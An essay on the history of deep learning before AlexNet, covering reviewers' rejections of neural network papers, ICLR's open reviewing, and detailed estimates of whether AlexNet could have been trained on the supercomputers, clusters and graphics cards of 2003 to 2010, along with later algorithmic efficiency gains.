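Mainstream researchers also complained about rejections. In 2006 the blog that later carried *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011* published a complaint about the rejection of a paper on Searn, a method for predicting structured outputs such as the grammatical labels of a whole sentence. Searn was not a neural network method. Its inventors wrote that it had beaten every other algorithm they tested on the same features, and that ICML had accepted the paper conditionally and then rejected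 it. The committee found the paper hard to read and its results not that significant, in a passage that the inventors called simply false.

Authors could also get hostile reviews from ICML in 2012, the year it accepted the paper by Farabet and colleagues. In comments published by ICML (2012), one rejected author complained of having to use an entire 4,000-character reply to explain the paper to a reviewer who, the author said, had hated it too much to read it. Another rejected author thought the reviewers were reasonable.

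Because reviewers make random errors, the rejection of one paper, even a very good one, is weak evidence of their attitude to its subject. Random error cannot explain why they would treat one subject worse than others. A dozen rejections would be stronger evidence if somebody had picked the papers at random, but the famous rejected papers became famous because they were good.

### What the conferences accepted

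The main conferences did publish work on neural networks in these years. The NORB comparison appeared at CVPR in 2004. NIPS published a paper by Bengio's group on layer-by-layer training at its 2006 meeting, a year before it refused the workshop. Hinton spoke at NIPS in 2009 and says he told a thousand people there to buy Nvidia graphics cards for machine learning.

LeCun says that in 2012 you could not get a paper into CVPR if you used neural networks, and that by 2014 you could not get one in if you didn't. His claim about 2012 is an exaggeration, because CVPR published *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, a paper on convolutional networks by Dan Ciresan, Ueli Meier and Jürgen Schmidhuber, that year.

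Researchers could also publish neural network papers elsewhere. In 2003, Simard and colleagues reported at a conference on document analysis that a convolutional network had set the record on handwritten digits. Neural networks had kept their reputation for reading characters in that field, and anyone interested in the result could have found it.

Reviewers probably made it harder for neural network papers to get into the main conferences, at NIPS and ICML until about 2007 and at CVPR until 2012, but they did not keep them out. How much harder is unknown. Nobody has shown that a rejection delayed the publication of a decisive result by more than a few months, so if reviewers did more serious damage, it must have been by reducing the number of people willing to work on the subject.

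### A small group with Canadian money

LeCun names Hinton's group in Toronto, Bengio's in Montreal, his own in New York and Andrew Ng's at Stanford as part of the revival. He leaves out Schmidhuber's in Switzerland and Simard's at Microsoft. Even with these and a few others, perhaps only a dozen groups worked on neural networks, at a time when most machine learning laboratories did something else.

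In 2004 Hinton, who had returned to Canada after a few years in Britain, started a CIFAR program on neural computation and perception, which gave some of them a reason to meet. It also paid for the 2007 workshop. LeCun says the program's explicit purpose was to rebuild a small community and revive the interest of other machine learning researchers. He thinks this took about ten years to succeed, roughly the time from the start of the program to the field's general adoption of neural networks after AlexNet.

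CIFAR's modest support kept a group together, and that group mattered later, since AlexNet came from Toronto. But we don't know what the same money would have achieved in 1998, when computers were slower and ImageNet did not exist, so a few more programs of this kind might not have brought the success forward. CIFAR may also have been lucky in its timing.

A story Hinton told Mitchell is a better clue to how the shortage of researchers held the field back. When ImageNet came out, he said, LeCun realized that convolutional networks could win the contest and tried to persuade his students and postdocs to enter, but they all declined. This is Hinton's account of someone else's laboratory, but if it is true, LeCun's group had the right method and a leader who knew what to do with it, and lacked only someone to do the work. Reviewers had no part in that decision. If the field had had fifty such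 laboratories, somebody would probably have agreed to enter.

Rejections may have contributed to that shortage. The graduate students Bengio struggled to recruit had good reason to ask whether they could publish. But they also knew which subjects their friends found exciting and which skills employers wanted. Nobody seems to have counted how many stayed away because of rejections.

### ICLR and open reviewing

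To address this problem, LeCun's pamphlet *A New Publishing Model in Computer Science* proposed that authors first put every paper in an open repository. Reviewers could then publish their opinions of it publicly, anonymously if they liked. He called this a market between papers and "reviewing entities", which could be anything from an established journal to a few people interested in the subject. An entity could endorse a paper but could not stop others from reading it.

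LeCun's opponents at the NIPS debate had reasonable worries. Hanna Wallach argued that hiding names protects authors at little-known institutions, and that an open repository reveals their names. Another participant feared that mistakes people made as beginners would follow them for the rest of their careers. LeCun replied that reviewers would behave better if everyone could read their reviews. He also said that as a student at an obscure French laboratory he had experienced prejudices that hiding names does not remove, such as prejudice against awkward English.

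He and Bengio tried a version of the idea at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which first met in 2013. The conference grew out of the yearly Snowbird workshop, where neural network researchers had met since 1986. Its first reviews show the process working as LeCun had hoped. In an exchange preserved in a dataset on Hugging Face, Danqi Chen, Richard Socher, Christopher Manning and Andrew Ng publicly thank their reviewers and say they have already added a missing comparison to the online version of their paper.

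KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* describes how the conference reviewed papers in 2016. Authors posted their papers in an open repository on the day they submitted them, in November. Anonymous reviewers published their criticisms and a score out of ten, and anyone else could comment under their own name. Authors then had until February to reply and improve their papers before the organizers decided. The writer, Zachary Lipton, a doctoral student with one paper accepted and one rejected, thought the reviews were very good. He had read at most twenty reviews before and could now read nearly 900. He noticed that several rejected papers became influential anyway, because everyone could read them.

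Most papers received no comments from the public, and Lipton reports that people asked him to comment on theirs, presumably hoping for praise. The market never replaced the committee, and ICLR still had organizers who accepted some papers and rejected others. ICLR also added a deadline to the conference calendar. Years later, in *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, Bengio complained that researchers now went from one conference deadline to the next about every two months.

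The conference started too late to shorten the long delay, since AlexNet had won its contest the year before. Open reviewing also did not stop reviewers from favoring fashionable methods. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* praises the researchers who kept working on neural networks despite discouragement, but complains that it has become difficult to publish anything else.

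## Could AlexNet have been trained on the computers of 2003?

Even if reviewers had favored neural networks, researchers would still have had to train one big enough to win. Hinton thinks the lack of data and computing power was the main problem. The part about computing power can be tested, because we know how much computation AlexNet needed and how fast many older machines were. The estimates below assume that somebody in 2003 already had AlexNet's design and ImageNet's photographs, neither of which existed then, and cover only whether the computers were good enough.

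### AlexNet's computing cost

A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and a computer's speed is the number of FLOP it does per second (FLOP/s). OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* uses two methods to estimate how many FLOP it took to train AlexNet.

One way is to count operations. To classify a photograph, AlexNet does about 0.72 billion multiply-adds, in which it multiplies a number by a weight and adds the product to a running sum. Each multiply-add is two FLOP. In training, the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, because it needs one set of products for the weights and another for the units below. A full training step therefore costs about three forward passes. AlexNet went through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times, so the total is

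0.72 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI prints 0.75 billion instead of 0.72 billion, which would give 4.9 × 10¹⁷, but this is only rounding.

The other way to estimate the computation is to start from the training time. Krizhevsky's two graphics cards, Nvidia GTX 580s, ran for five to six days. Each has a theoretical top speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. If they ran at a third of that speed, they did about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in total. The two estimates agree closely, though the one-third figure is a guess from experience, and OpenAI aims only to be right within a factor of two or three.

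If the count is right, each card actually ran at about half a trillion FLOP/s. Computers nearly always run much slower than their specified speed when training networks, and for older machines we often have only the specification or a benchmark score.

### System X

In the fall of 2003, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Apple Power Macs into a supercomputer called System X. TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, placed it third in the world. Its theoretical peak was 17.6 trillion FLOP/s, and it reached 10.28 trillion on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations. Virginia Tech Magazine's *Great Expectations* (2010) puts the total cost at $6.5 million, including later upgrades. The two faster machines, in Japan and at Los Alamos, had each cost more than ten times as much.

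At its speed on the Linpack benchmark, System X would have done AlexNet's arithmetic in about 13 hours. Training a network would have been less efficient than Linpack. A reasonable guess is a quarter of the benchmark speed, at which the arithmetic would have taken about two days. OpenAI assumes that ordinary processors reach 17% of their theoretical speed when they train networks, which gives a similar time for System X, 44 hours.

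This estimate may even be pessimistic. Linpack measures speed with 64-bit numbers, but neural networks need only 32 bits, and many processors handle 32-bit numbers much faster. The University of Kentucky (2003) built a cluster in the same year that was two and a half times as fast with 32-bit numbers as with 64-bit ones.

### Sharing 60 million weights

These figures leave out the time the machines spend communicating. The simplest way to divide the work is to give every machine a copy of the network and different photographs. Each machine computes how its photographs would change the weights. The machines then add up these changes and apply the total to every copy before the next batch.

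Training updated AlexNet's weights after every 128 photographs, which makes about 840,000 updates in 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs. The 60 million weights take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each. For each update, the machines would have to sum their corrections to the weights, and even with a good routine each machine would send and receive about twice that amount of data. System X had InfiniBand, an expensive kind of network that could carry roughly a gigabyte per second, so each exchange would take about half a second. These exchanges would add about five days to the training, more than the arithmetic itself would take.

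With one photograph per machine, a batch of 128 would also leave most of the 1,100 machines idle. If the 128 working machines ran at a quarter of their benchmark speed, each update would take 1.9 seconds for arithmetic and half a second for sharing results, and 840,000 updates would take 23 days. Splitting each photograph among eight or nine machines would use all of System X and cut the total to about a week, if the extra traffic took no time.

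Bigger batches would help more. With 1,100 photographs per update, the run would need only 98,000 updates and take less than three days. However, OpenAI dates the use of huge batches to 2016 and 2017, and a team in 2003 would have had to work out how to train well with them. The team could also have divided the work more efficiently. About 58 million of AlexNet's weights are in its last three layers, which account for less than a tenth of the arithmetic. If a few machines handled those layers, the others would have to share only about two million weights.

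A single run on System X would therefore have taken between three days and three and a half weeks, depending on how good the programmers were. That is slower than the headline figure of 13 hours, but still practical.

### Cheaper clusters

People were already training large networks on clusters. Aberdeen, Baxter and Edwards (2000), in *92c/MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster*, describe Bunyip, a machine with 196 Pentium III processors that cost $150,913. They used it to train a network with 1.73 million weights, almost thirty times as many as LeCun's 1998 network. Training ran at 163 billion FLOP/s, and the longest run lasted 57 hours and used about a fifteenth of the computation that AlexNet needed.

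At that speed Bunyip would have done AlexNet's arithmetic in 33 days, but its network was too slow to make training AlexNet practical in 2000. Its processors communicated over ordinary office Ethernet at 100 megabits per second, and a standard routine took 8.5 seconds to add up the changes to 1.73 million weights. At the same rate, AlexNet's 60 million weights would have taken about five minutes. Repeating this for each of AlexNet's 840,000 training steps would have taken about eight years.

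Kentucky's cluster, KASY0, consisted of 128 PCs and cost $39,454, which a good laboratory could afford. After some tuning it reached 482.6 billion FLOP/s on the 32-bit version of Linpack, enough to do AlexNet's arithmetic in 11 days. But it had the same weakness, a slow network. A single 100-megabit Ethernet line, running at its full rated speed, would need 38 seconds to carry the traffic for one update, or about a year for the whole run. The builders were proud that less than 11% of the cost went on networking, the part that AlexNet would have needed most. Gigabit Ethernet, which some clusters of the time already had, would have cut the year to about five weeks.

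In 2003 a laboratory could buy processors with enough FLOP/s to train AlexNet for the price of a car, but connecting the machines with a network fast enough to train one large model across them cost far more. Estimates based only on FLOP/s therefore give too early a date for when AlexNet could have been trained.

### Graphics cards before 2009

A graphics card avoids much of this problem because it has many small processors next to a shared memory. It was designed to compute the colors of many pixels at once, and it can also compute many of the products in a neural network at once.

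Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used a graphics card to run a small network that detected text in images, 11 by 11 pixels at a time. The task took 11.7 seconds on an ordinary processor and 0.53 seconds on the card, an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro. Almost nine tenths of the 0.53 seconds went to preparing the data as textures, the images that a game wraps around its objects. The twenty-fold speedup applied only to running a network that had already learned its weights, because Oh and Jung did not train on the card.

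Steinkraus, Buck and Simard used graphics cards for machine learning at Microsoft, as they described in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005). Training a handwriting recognizer could take three weeks or more, depending on the language, so they had reason to want more speed. They were also wary of special hardware. One of them had seen or taken part in several failed attempts with unusual chips and parallel computers, which were expensive, badly documented and soon obsolete. A graphics card cost $200 to $500, and the games market would keep funding better ones. They considered running SVMs on the card too, but decided that these needed too much memory access.

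The programming was awkward. The card could only draw triangles, so the programmers had to express each step of backpropagation as the coloring of a rectangle, using about twenty small drawing programs. Copying results back from the card was very slow, and neither manufacturer would disclose how its cache, a small fast store for recently used numbers, was organized.

One of their two cards, the ATI Radeon X800, trained the network poorly because it stored numbers in 24 bits, only 16 of which held the digits. If a weight is 0.5 and a correction is 0.000003, the sum rounds back to 0.5. A thousand such corrections in a row should move the weight by 0.003, but they leave it unchanged. The network ended up with about twice the usual error rate. The other card, the Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra, used 32 bits and was as accurate as an ordinary processor.

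The Nvidia card trained the largest network tested 3.3 times as fast as a 3 GHz Pentium 4 running the researchers' own code. Switching to Intel's math library made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, which left the card about 1.5 times as fast as the Pentium.

Their measurements give a rough idea of how long AlexNet would have taken on a card in 2005:

- The network had 784 inputs, 1,000 middle units and 10 outputs, so about 794,000 weights.
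- With three multiply-adds per weight, training on one image takes 4.8 million FLOP.
- The Pentium handled 89 images per second and the card 3.3 times as many, about 294, which makes 1.4 billion FLOP/s.
- At that speed, 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP take 3.4 × 10⁸ seconds, or roughly eleven years.

This is too pessimistic, because Steinkraus and colleagues updated the weights after every image. Each time, the card had to read every weight from memory and write it back, so it spent much of its time waiting. Each PC in KASY0 had done almost three times as many FLOP/s two years earlier, on a task that let it reuse the numbers it had fetched. A card could also have reused numbers if it had processed photographs in batches of 128. But even if batching had made it ten times as fast, one run would have taken about a year, and the card's memory, typically 256 megabytes, was barely enough for AlexNet's weights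 alone.

A laboratory training convolutional networks in 2006 lost little speed by ignoring graphics cards. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) rearranged each convolution into one large matrix multiplication. This made training and recognition 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast on an ordinary processor and 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast on a graphics card. Most of the gain came from better code, and the card added perhaps a third more speed.

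### Graphics cards from 2009

By 2009 programmers could write for Nvidia's cards in CUDA, a version of the C language, and no longer had to express their calculations as graphics operations. The cards had also improved a lot.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used a GTX 280 graphics card for the layer-by-layer training that was popular at the time. The recent deep networks they listed had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, and they said they wanted 100 million. Training a network of that size took about a day on the card instead of several weeks.

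Their largest speedup in training, 72.6 times, was for a single layer with 45 million weights. This somewhat overstates the card's advantage. On a layer with four million weights, the card was only 16 times as fast as the dual-core processor, mostly because the processor worked about four times as efficiently on the smaller layer. AlexNet's training time depends on the card's own speed. On the larger layer, the card processed a million examples in 1,726 seconds. Their method takes about five multiply-adds per weight for each example, so the card was doing around 260 billion FLOP/s. At that speed AlexNet would take three weeks to train, compared with the estimate of eleven years for four years earlier.

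Better programming accounts for a good part of this. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices on a graphics card took about 20 milliseconds, of which 0.5% was spent on computation and the rest on moving the numbers on and off the card. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the weights on the card throughout training and sent it examples in large blocks.

Their estimate is for large, fully connected layers, which suit a graphics card particularly well. *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (Scherer and Behnke, 2009) provides a check with a convolutional network. A full training step on a GTX 285 took 34.1 milliseconds per image of 512 by 512 pixels. AlexNet saw 108 million images, counting repeats, so training it at that rate would take 43 days. Scherer and Behnke's network was different from AlexNet, but a card of that generation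 would probably have needed three to six weeks.

An ordinary processor took 3.75 seconds per image, and at that rate training AlexNet would have taken 13 years. Scherer and Behnke wrote that studying deep convolutional networks on high-resolution images had been impossible until then. They were promoting a new method, and they compared it with code that used only one of the processor's cores. But training on all four cores would still have taken more than three years.

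Memory was still tight. Both cards had one gigabyte, and Scherer and Behnke had to merge two kinds of layer to reduce their network's memory use. AlexNet's weights, with the two extra numbers that training usually stores for each, take up 0.72 gigabytes, not counting any photographs. A team in 2009 would have had to spread AlexNet over several cards, as Krizhevsky later did with three-gigabyte cards. He had already developed a way to spread the training of another kind of network over several machines for *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009).

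*Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2011), by Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, reports that moving their program from a GTX 285 to the next-generation GTX 480 made it two to three times as fast. The new card had a general-purpose cache, which also made it easier to program. The same Swiss group had set the 2010 record on handwritten digits. Their 2011 convolutional networks trained 10 to 60 times as fast on graphics cards as on a processor. For one large network, a single pass through the training images took 35 minutes on the card and more than 35 hours on the processor.

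### The cost of finding out what works

The estimates so far cover one training run by someone who knew exactly what to do, but a new network usually takes more than one attempt to get right. Cireşan and colleagues write that people usually set many parts of a convolutional network by trial and error, and they wanted speed so that they could try more settings.

For NORB, the photographs of toys, they report averages over 250 training runs. At about five passes through the data each, these runs add up to some 25 days on one graphics card, or six days on the four cards they owned. A single processor, at a sixtieth of the speed, would have taken four years. A group without graphics cards could have trained one of these networks but could not have done the whole study.

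Suppose AlexNet took the equivalent of 20 full training runs to get right. This is a guess, and a careful team could lower the number by testing ideas on small networks. With two GTX 580s, 20 runs take less than four months. On System X, with 128 machines per run, eight runs would fit at once and each would last 23 days, so 20 runs would occupy the whole supercomputer for about ten weeks. If the machine was useful for four years, ten weeks would account for about $300,000 of its price, before electricity and staff. A research agency could have afforded that, but it would have been a lot to spend on a method that most of the field had given up on.

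### Possible for someone

Still, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech with the right idea could probably have got the time on System X to train AlexNet. A committee of three professors approved projects in one or two days and turned down only a handful each year. Few projects used all of System X at once, but one simulation of DNA used about a tenth of it, or roughly 110 machines, which was almost enough for one AlexNet run. Researchers elsewhere could apply to the national supercomputer centers, where approval took between three months and a year and jobs then waited in a queue. System X was unstable at first, so 2004 is a more realistic date than 2003.

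Even if AlexNet could have been trained eight years earlier, it doesn't follow that the field wasted those years. The same reasoning would imply that it also wasted the years between 2012 and the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated the largest network that anyone could have trained on GTX 580s in 2012 by simulating how quickly the cards can calculate and pass data to one another. The limit was about 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, which is roughly the computing behind GPT-4 and about 200 million times what AlexNet used. Reaching it would have taken 16 million cards, which alone would have cost around $5 billion.

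Some of the simulation's inputs are guesses, such as the delay when two cards exchange a message, and it ignores whether Nvidia could have made enough cards. Nobody in 2012 knew how to build GPT-4 either. Hardly anyone would say that researchers neglected large language models in 2012 by not spending $5 billion on them, because there was no good reason yet to expect a return. A supercomputer run in 2004 would have been far cheaper, but researchers would likewise have had no good reason to expect a return. The existence of a machine is therefore weak evidence that anyone should have used it for neural networks.

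Some evidence also suggests that more enthusiasm would not have changed what people spent. OpenAI extended its estimates back to 1959 and found that the computing used in well-known results doubled about every two years until 2012, in line with the falling price of chips. Periods of excitement and disappointment made little difference to this rate. The older estimates are reliable only to within a factor of ten or so and cover only famous results, but they suggest that even keen researchers trained on whatever they could easily afford.

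By 2012 Google was spending more. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes how the company trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines, using ordinary processors and letting machines update the weights without waiting for one another. Clusters could evidently train very large networks once somebody with enough money and good programmers wanted to do it, but Google's run used 16,000 processor cores, about seven times as many as System X had.

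### Affordable for a typical laboratory

The table gives the estimates for a single run of AlexNet on each machine.

| Machine | Price | Arithmetic | Sharing weights between machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunyip, 2000 | $150,913 | 33 days | about 8 years |
| KASY0, 2003 | $39,454 | 11 days | up to a year |
| System X, 2003 | $6.5 million with upgrades | 13 hours to 2 days | about 5 days |
| One GeForce 6800 Ultra, 2005 | $500 or less | about 11 years, less with batches | none |
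| One GTX 280 or 285, 2009 | a few hundred dollars | 3 to 6 weeks, if memory allowed | none |
| Two GTX 580s, 2012 | about $600 | 5 to 6 days in all (actual) | included |

A laboratory's own cluster was an option between the supercomputer and the graphics card. The 128 machines of System X needed for one run were worth about $750,000. By Virginia Tech Magazine's estimate, processors double in speed every 18 months for the same money. If the networks linking the machines improved as quickly, a similar cluster would have cost about $190,000 in 2007. One run would have taken 23 days, and 20 runs fifteen months. By the middle of 2008, the same money would have bought a cluster twice as fast, and the 20 runs would have taken about eight months, which a rich university group or a company could have managed.

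For a typical laboratory, with a few thousand dollars for equipment, graphics cards were the only realistic choice. The earliest AlexNet could have been trained on them is the end of 2009. By then Scherer and Behnke's group in Bonn had two desktop machines with eight cards each, and planned to use them to train large convolutional networks on high-resolution photographs. Together, the 16 cards could do about four times as many FLOP/s as Krizhevsky's pair of GTX 580s. That was enough for 20 runs of AlexNet in one to two months, if the runs divided neatly among the cards. With the GTX 480, which came out in 2010, an ordinary group with three or four cards could have done the 20 runs in about two months.

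Enough computing power to develop AlexNet was available by about 2004 to someone with a supercomputer, by 2008 to a group with its own expensive cluster, and by 2010 to a typical laboratory. Each date could be off by a year or two, and tricks discovered later would have made them all earlier. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012, only about two years after a typical laboratory could first have afforded to develop it and three years after ImageNet's photographs became available.

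## How much better could neural networks have been on the same old machines?

These dates are based on the assumption that a team in 2004 or 2010 would have trained AlexNet the way Krizhevsky did. A better recipe would have reached the same accuracy with fewer operations, and so on an older computer. If such recipes were easy to find, and people missed them because hardly anyone was looking, neglect delayed the field even while computers were slow.

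### Rebuilding the 1989 digit reader

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, tested how much later know-how would have improved LeCun's digit reader. He rebuilt the version from another 1989 paper by the same group, a convolutional network with 9,760 weights. The group had trained it on 7,291 handwritten digits of 16 by 16 pixels and tested it on 2,007 others. Training took three days on a Sun workstation and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

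The copy could not be exact. Karpathy believes the original digits are lost, so he simulated them by shrinking MNIST digits and drawing the same number at random. He also had to guess the starting weights and how two of the layers were connected. His copy misread 4.09% of the test digits, compared with 5.0% in the original paper. He then made these changes, each on top of the previous ones:

| Change | Passes through the training digits | Test error |
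|---|---|---|
| None (copy of the 1989 network) | 23 | 4.09% |
| Cross-entropy instead of squared error | 23 | 4.38% |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient steps | 23 | 3.59% |
| Digits shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and rectified linear units | 80 | 1.59% |

Cross-entropy scores a network by the probability it gives to the right answer. AdamW adjusts the size of each weight's correction separately. Together the changes removed about 60% of the errors, and the finished network would have read digits as quickly as before. Karpathy estimates that training would have taken almost four times as long, or nearly 12 days on the 1989 workstation. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) wrongly describes the improvement as needing no extra computing.

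The individual steps are less certain than the total. Cross-entropy appeared to add six errors, which could be chance. Karpathy also seems to have checked the error on the same test digits while choosing his changes, which makes the result look a little too good. But neither problem could explain a fall from 82 errors to 32.

Some of this know-how was available by the 1990s. Shifting the digits cut the error of Karpathy's network the most, by 1.4 percentage points, and SVM researchers were already using distorted copies in 1996. *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) credits a 1988 paper with noticing the advantage of cross-entropy. Simard and colleagues used both techniques in 2003, and cross-entropy cut the error of their ordinary network from 0.9% to 0.7% when it was trained on warped digits. AdamW and dropout, which arrived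 late, cut the error of Karpathy's network by another 1.4 points.

Karpathy also trained on 50,000 digits instead of 7,291. The error fell to 2.74% without the other changes and to 1.25% with all of them. He mentions the cost of labeling, but computing time would have been a problem too. The run without the other changes made 100 passes through the data, so the network saw about 30 times as many digits as in the original training. That would have taken three months on the Sun workstation.

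After that he ran out of easy improvements. A small vision transformer, a much newer design, did worse than the convolutional network of the same size. He thinks many other inventions of the past 33 years matter only in much larger networks, and concludes that in 1989 he would soon have needed a bigger computer.

### Three cheap tricks

Rectified linear units, better starting weights and dropout all came into use for deep networks between 2010 and 2012. None of them needs special hardware, and each takes only a few lines of code.

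A rectified linear unit passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Earlier networks typically used S-shaped curves, which are nearly flat at both ends. One common curve, tanh, has a slope of about 0.01 at an input of 3, so backpropagation passes back only about a hundredth of the error signal. The rectified unit's slope there is 1. Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, used it in a kind of network common in layer-by-layer training. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, found that it worked as well as tanh or better in ordinary multi-layer networks.

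The rectifier function was older. Wikipedia's *Rectifier (neural networks)* cites a 2000 article in *Nature* about a silicon circuit and a 2001 NIPS paper on "threshold-linear" networks. Someone could easily have tried it in a digit reader in 1995 but might not have kept it. Karpathy found that using rectified units in the 1989 network, without dropout, made no substantial difference.

The better starting weights were an even smaller change. In a network with 1,000 units per layer, the usual rule drew each weight at random between −0.032 and 0.032. Glorot and Bengio calculated that at the start of training this shrinks the error signal to about 58% of its size at every layer, so after four layers only a ninth is left. They proposed the range

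±√(6 / (units in the layer below + units in the layer above))

which is ±0.055 here and keeps the signal roughly the same size. For layers of equal width, the discovery amounts to multiplying the old starting weights by √3. On a difficult artificial task, naming the shapes in small pictures, it cut the error of tanh networks from 27.2% to 15.6%. On MNIST it cut it only from 1.76% to 1.64%, which few people would have noticed. LeCun's group may have had part of the idea in 1989. Karpathy thinks their paper already scaled the starting weights to the number of incoming connections, though the formula in the copy he read looks garbled.

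Dropout switches off a random half of the middle units for each training example, so no unit can rely on particular others to correct its mistakes. The finished network uses all the units, with their outgoing weights halved. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues first tried it on MNIST in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). The best published result for an ordinary network trained without distorted copies or pre-training was 160 errors. Dropout reduced this to about 130, and to about 110 when they also dropped a fifth of the pixels.

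Dropout mattered more on photographs. On the 2010 ImageNet contest data, a convolutional network got 48.6% of the images wrong without dropout and 42.4% with it. The best earlier result was 45.7%, so the network beat it only with dropout. The closest earlier idea to dropout was bagging, a 1996 method that averages many models trained on different random selections of the data.

The experiments behind dropout and the starting weights could have been run about ten years earlier. The smallest dropout network for MNIST had 1.28 million weights and was trained on 60,000 digits, 3,000 times each. At six FLOP per weight per digit, that is 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. One of Glorot and Bengio's deepest networks needed about 1.5 × 10¹⁵. A well-programmed PC of the early 2000s trained networks at around a billion FLOP/s, so either run would have taken a little over two weeks. By Karpathy's figures, the Sun workstation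 ran at only about 250,000 FLOP/s and would have needed almost two centuries.

Somebody with a dozen PCs could therefore have found these tricks in about 2001. Someone might even have discovered dropout in 1989, since the run in Karpathy's last row would take only ten to twelve days on the Sun. But that run classified just 12 more of the 2,007 test digits correctly, and it also used longer training, so the gain would have been easy to dismiss as luck.

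### Deep networks without pre-training

For several years after 2006, many researchers thought that deep networks needed layer-by-layer pre-training. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, who set the 2010 record on MNIST, doubted this. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), they wondered whether people could simply train very big plain networks, and asked "Why is there no literature on this?" Their answer was partly that deep networks had looked no better than shallow ones, and partly that training big ones on an ordinary processor took weeks or months.

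"Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition" (2010) reported that networks with up to 12 million weights, trained by plain backpropagation, got below 1% error in less than two hours on a graphics card. The card was 40 times as fast as a 2008 processor, which was by the paper's estimate at least 20 times as fast as those of the late 1990s. Getting below 1% would therefore have taken about three days on the 2008 processor and roughly two months on one from the late 1990s. A patient researcher could have shown well before 2006 that pre-training was unnecessary for digits, given enough distorted copies of the training images.

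Setting the record itself took almost five days on the card and would have taken about ten years on a late-1990s processor. That supports Schmidhuber's emphasis on hardware, but the experiment also shows that a mistaken belief had survived partly because so few people had tested it.

Researchers soon found the same result on other tasks. Glorot's paper on rectified units reported that deep networks could reach their best performance without pre-training when there was plenty of labeled data. In *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013) also skipped pre-training when they trained networks on 300 hours of recorded conversation.

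### The 44-fold saving

AlexNet already used rectified units and dropout, so those techniques cannot further reduce the computation it needs. To measure how much computation later techniques would have saved, Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained 15 well-known networks, including AlexNet, and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They got the figures for a sixteenth, EfficientNet, from its designers. To match AlexNet, a network had to include the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images, as their copy of AlexNet did.

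AlexNet needed 90 passes through the training photographs to reach its accuracy. EfficientNet, from 2019, matched it in four passes, with about half as many operations per photograph, so its training took 44 times less computing. GoogLeNet, from 2014, had already cut the computing by a factor of 4.3. Hernandez and Brown credit several ideas, including sparser connections, rescaling the numbers inside the network during training, and connections that skip layers.

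Dividing AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by 44 gives 1.1 × 10¹⁶. At a billion FLOP/s, a single PC from the early 2000s would have needed about four months for this training, compared with 15 years for the original AlexNet. Using one PC would also have avoided the slow connections between machines that made clusters so inefficient. Four months is probably optimistic, because the newer designs reduce arithmetic more than memory traffic, so an old processor would have spent more of its time waiting for data.

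The 44-fold saving may also be overstated. Hernandez and Brown point out that AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data. If Krizhevsky had stopped there, they would have calculated a 30-fold saving. They also adjusted how quickly the training steps shrank in every network they retrained except AlexNet, which often made the newer ones look two to four times as efficient. This doesn't affect EfficientNet's figure, but it may have inflated GoogLeNet's.

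Erdil and Besiroglu object that the answer depends on the accuracy required. In their model, the computing needed to name 60% of the photographs correctly on the first guess halves every 7.7 months. For 88%, it halves every 0.7 months, because early designs could hardly reach that level. Their overall estimate is a halving every nine months, with a range of 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, the reduction in computing could therefore be anywhere from about tenfold to two-millionfold. Even a tenfold reduction would have cut the PC's 15 years to 18 months.

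They think 44 is more likely too low than too high, and Hernandez and Brown agree. The measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out any compute that AlexNet itself saved over earlier designs.

### What it cost to find the savings

A researcher in 2003 would have had to find the better methods before using them, and many of the efficiency gains came from experiments that themselves needed a lot of computing. EfficientNet's designers used an automated search over possible networks. Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run, so their 44-fold figure leaves out the computing used for this search.

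Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the computing used in the papers that introduced 36 techniques found in recent language models. The experiments for AdamW, which Karpathy borrowed for his digit reader, took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, as much as training AlexNet 37 times. System X, running at a quarter of its benchmark speed, would have needed eleven weeks to run them. Barnett's totals leave out unpublished failed experiments, so the true figures are higher. But researchers with less computing might have managed with smaller experiments, and a quarter of the techniques needed hardly any. A single dropout run on MNIST took about a ten-thousandth as much computing as the AdamW experiments.

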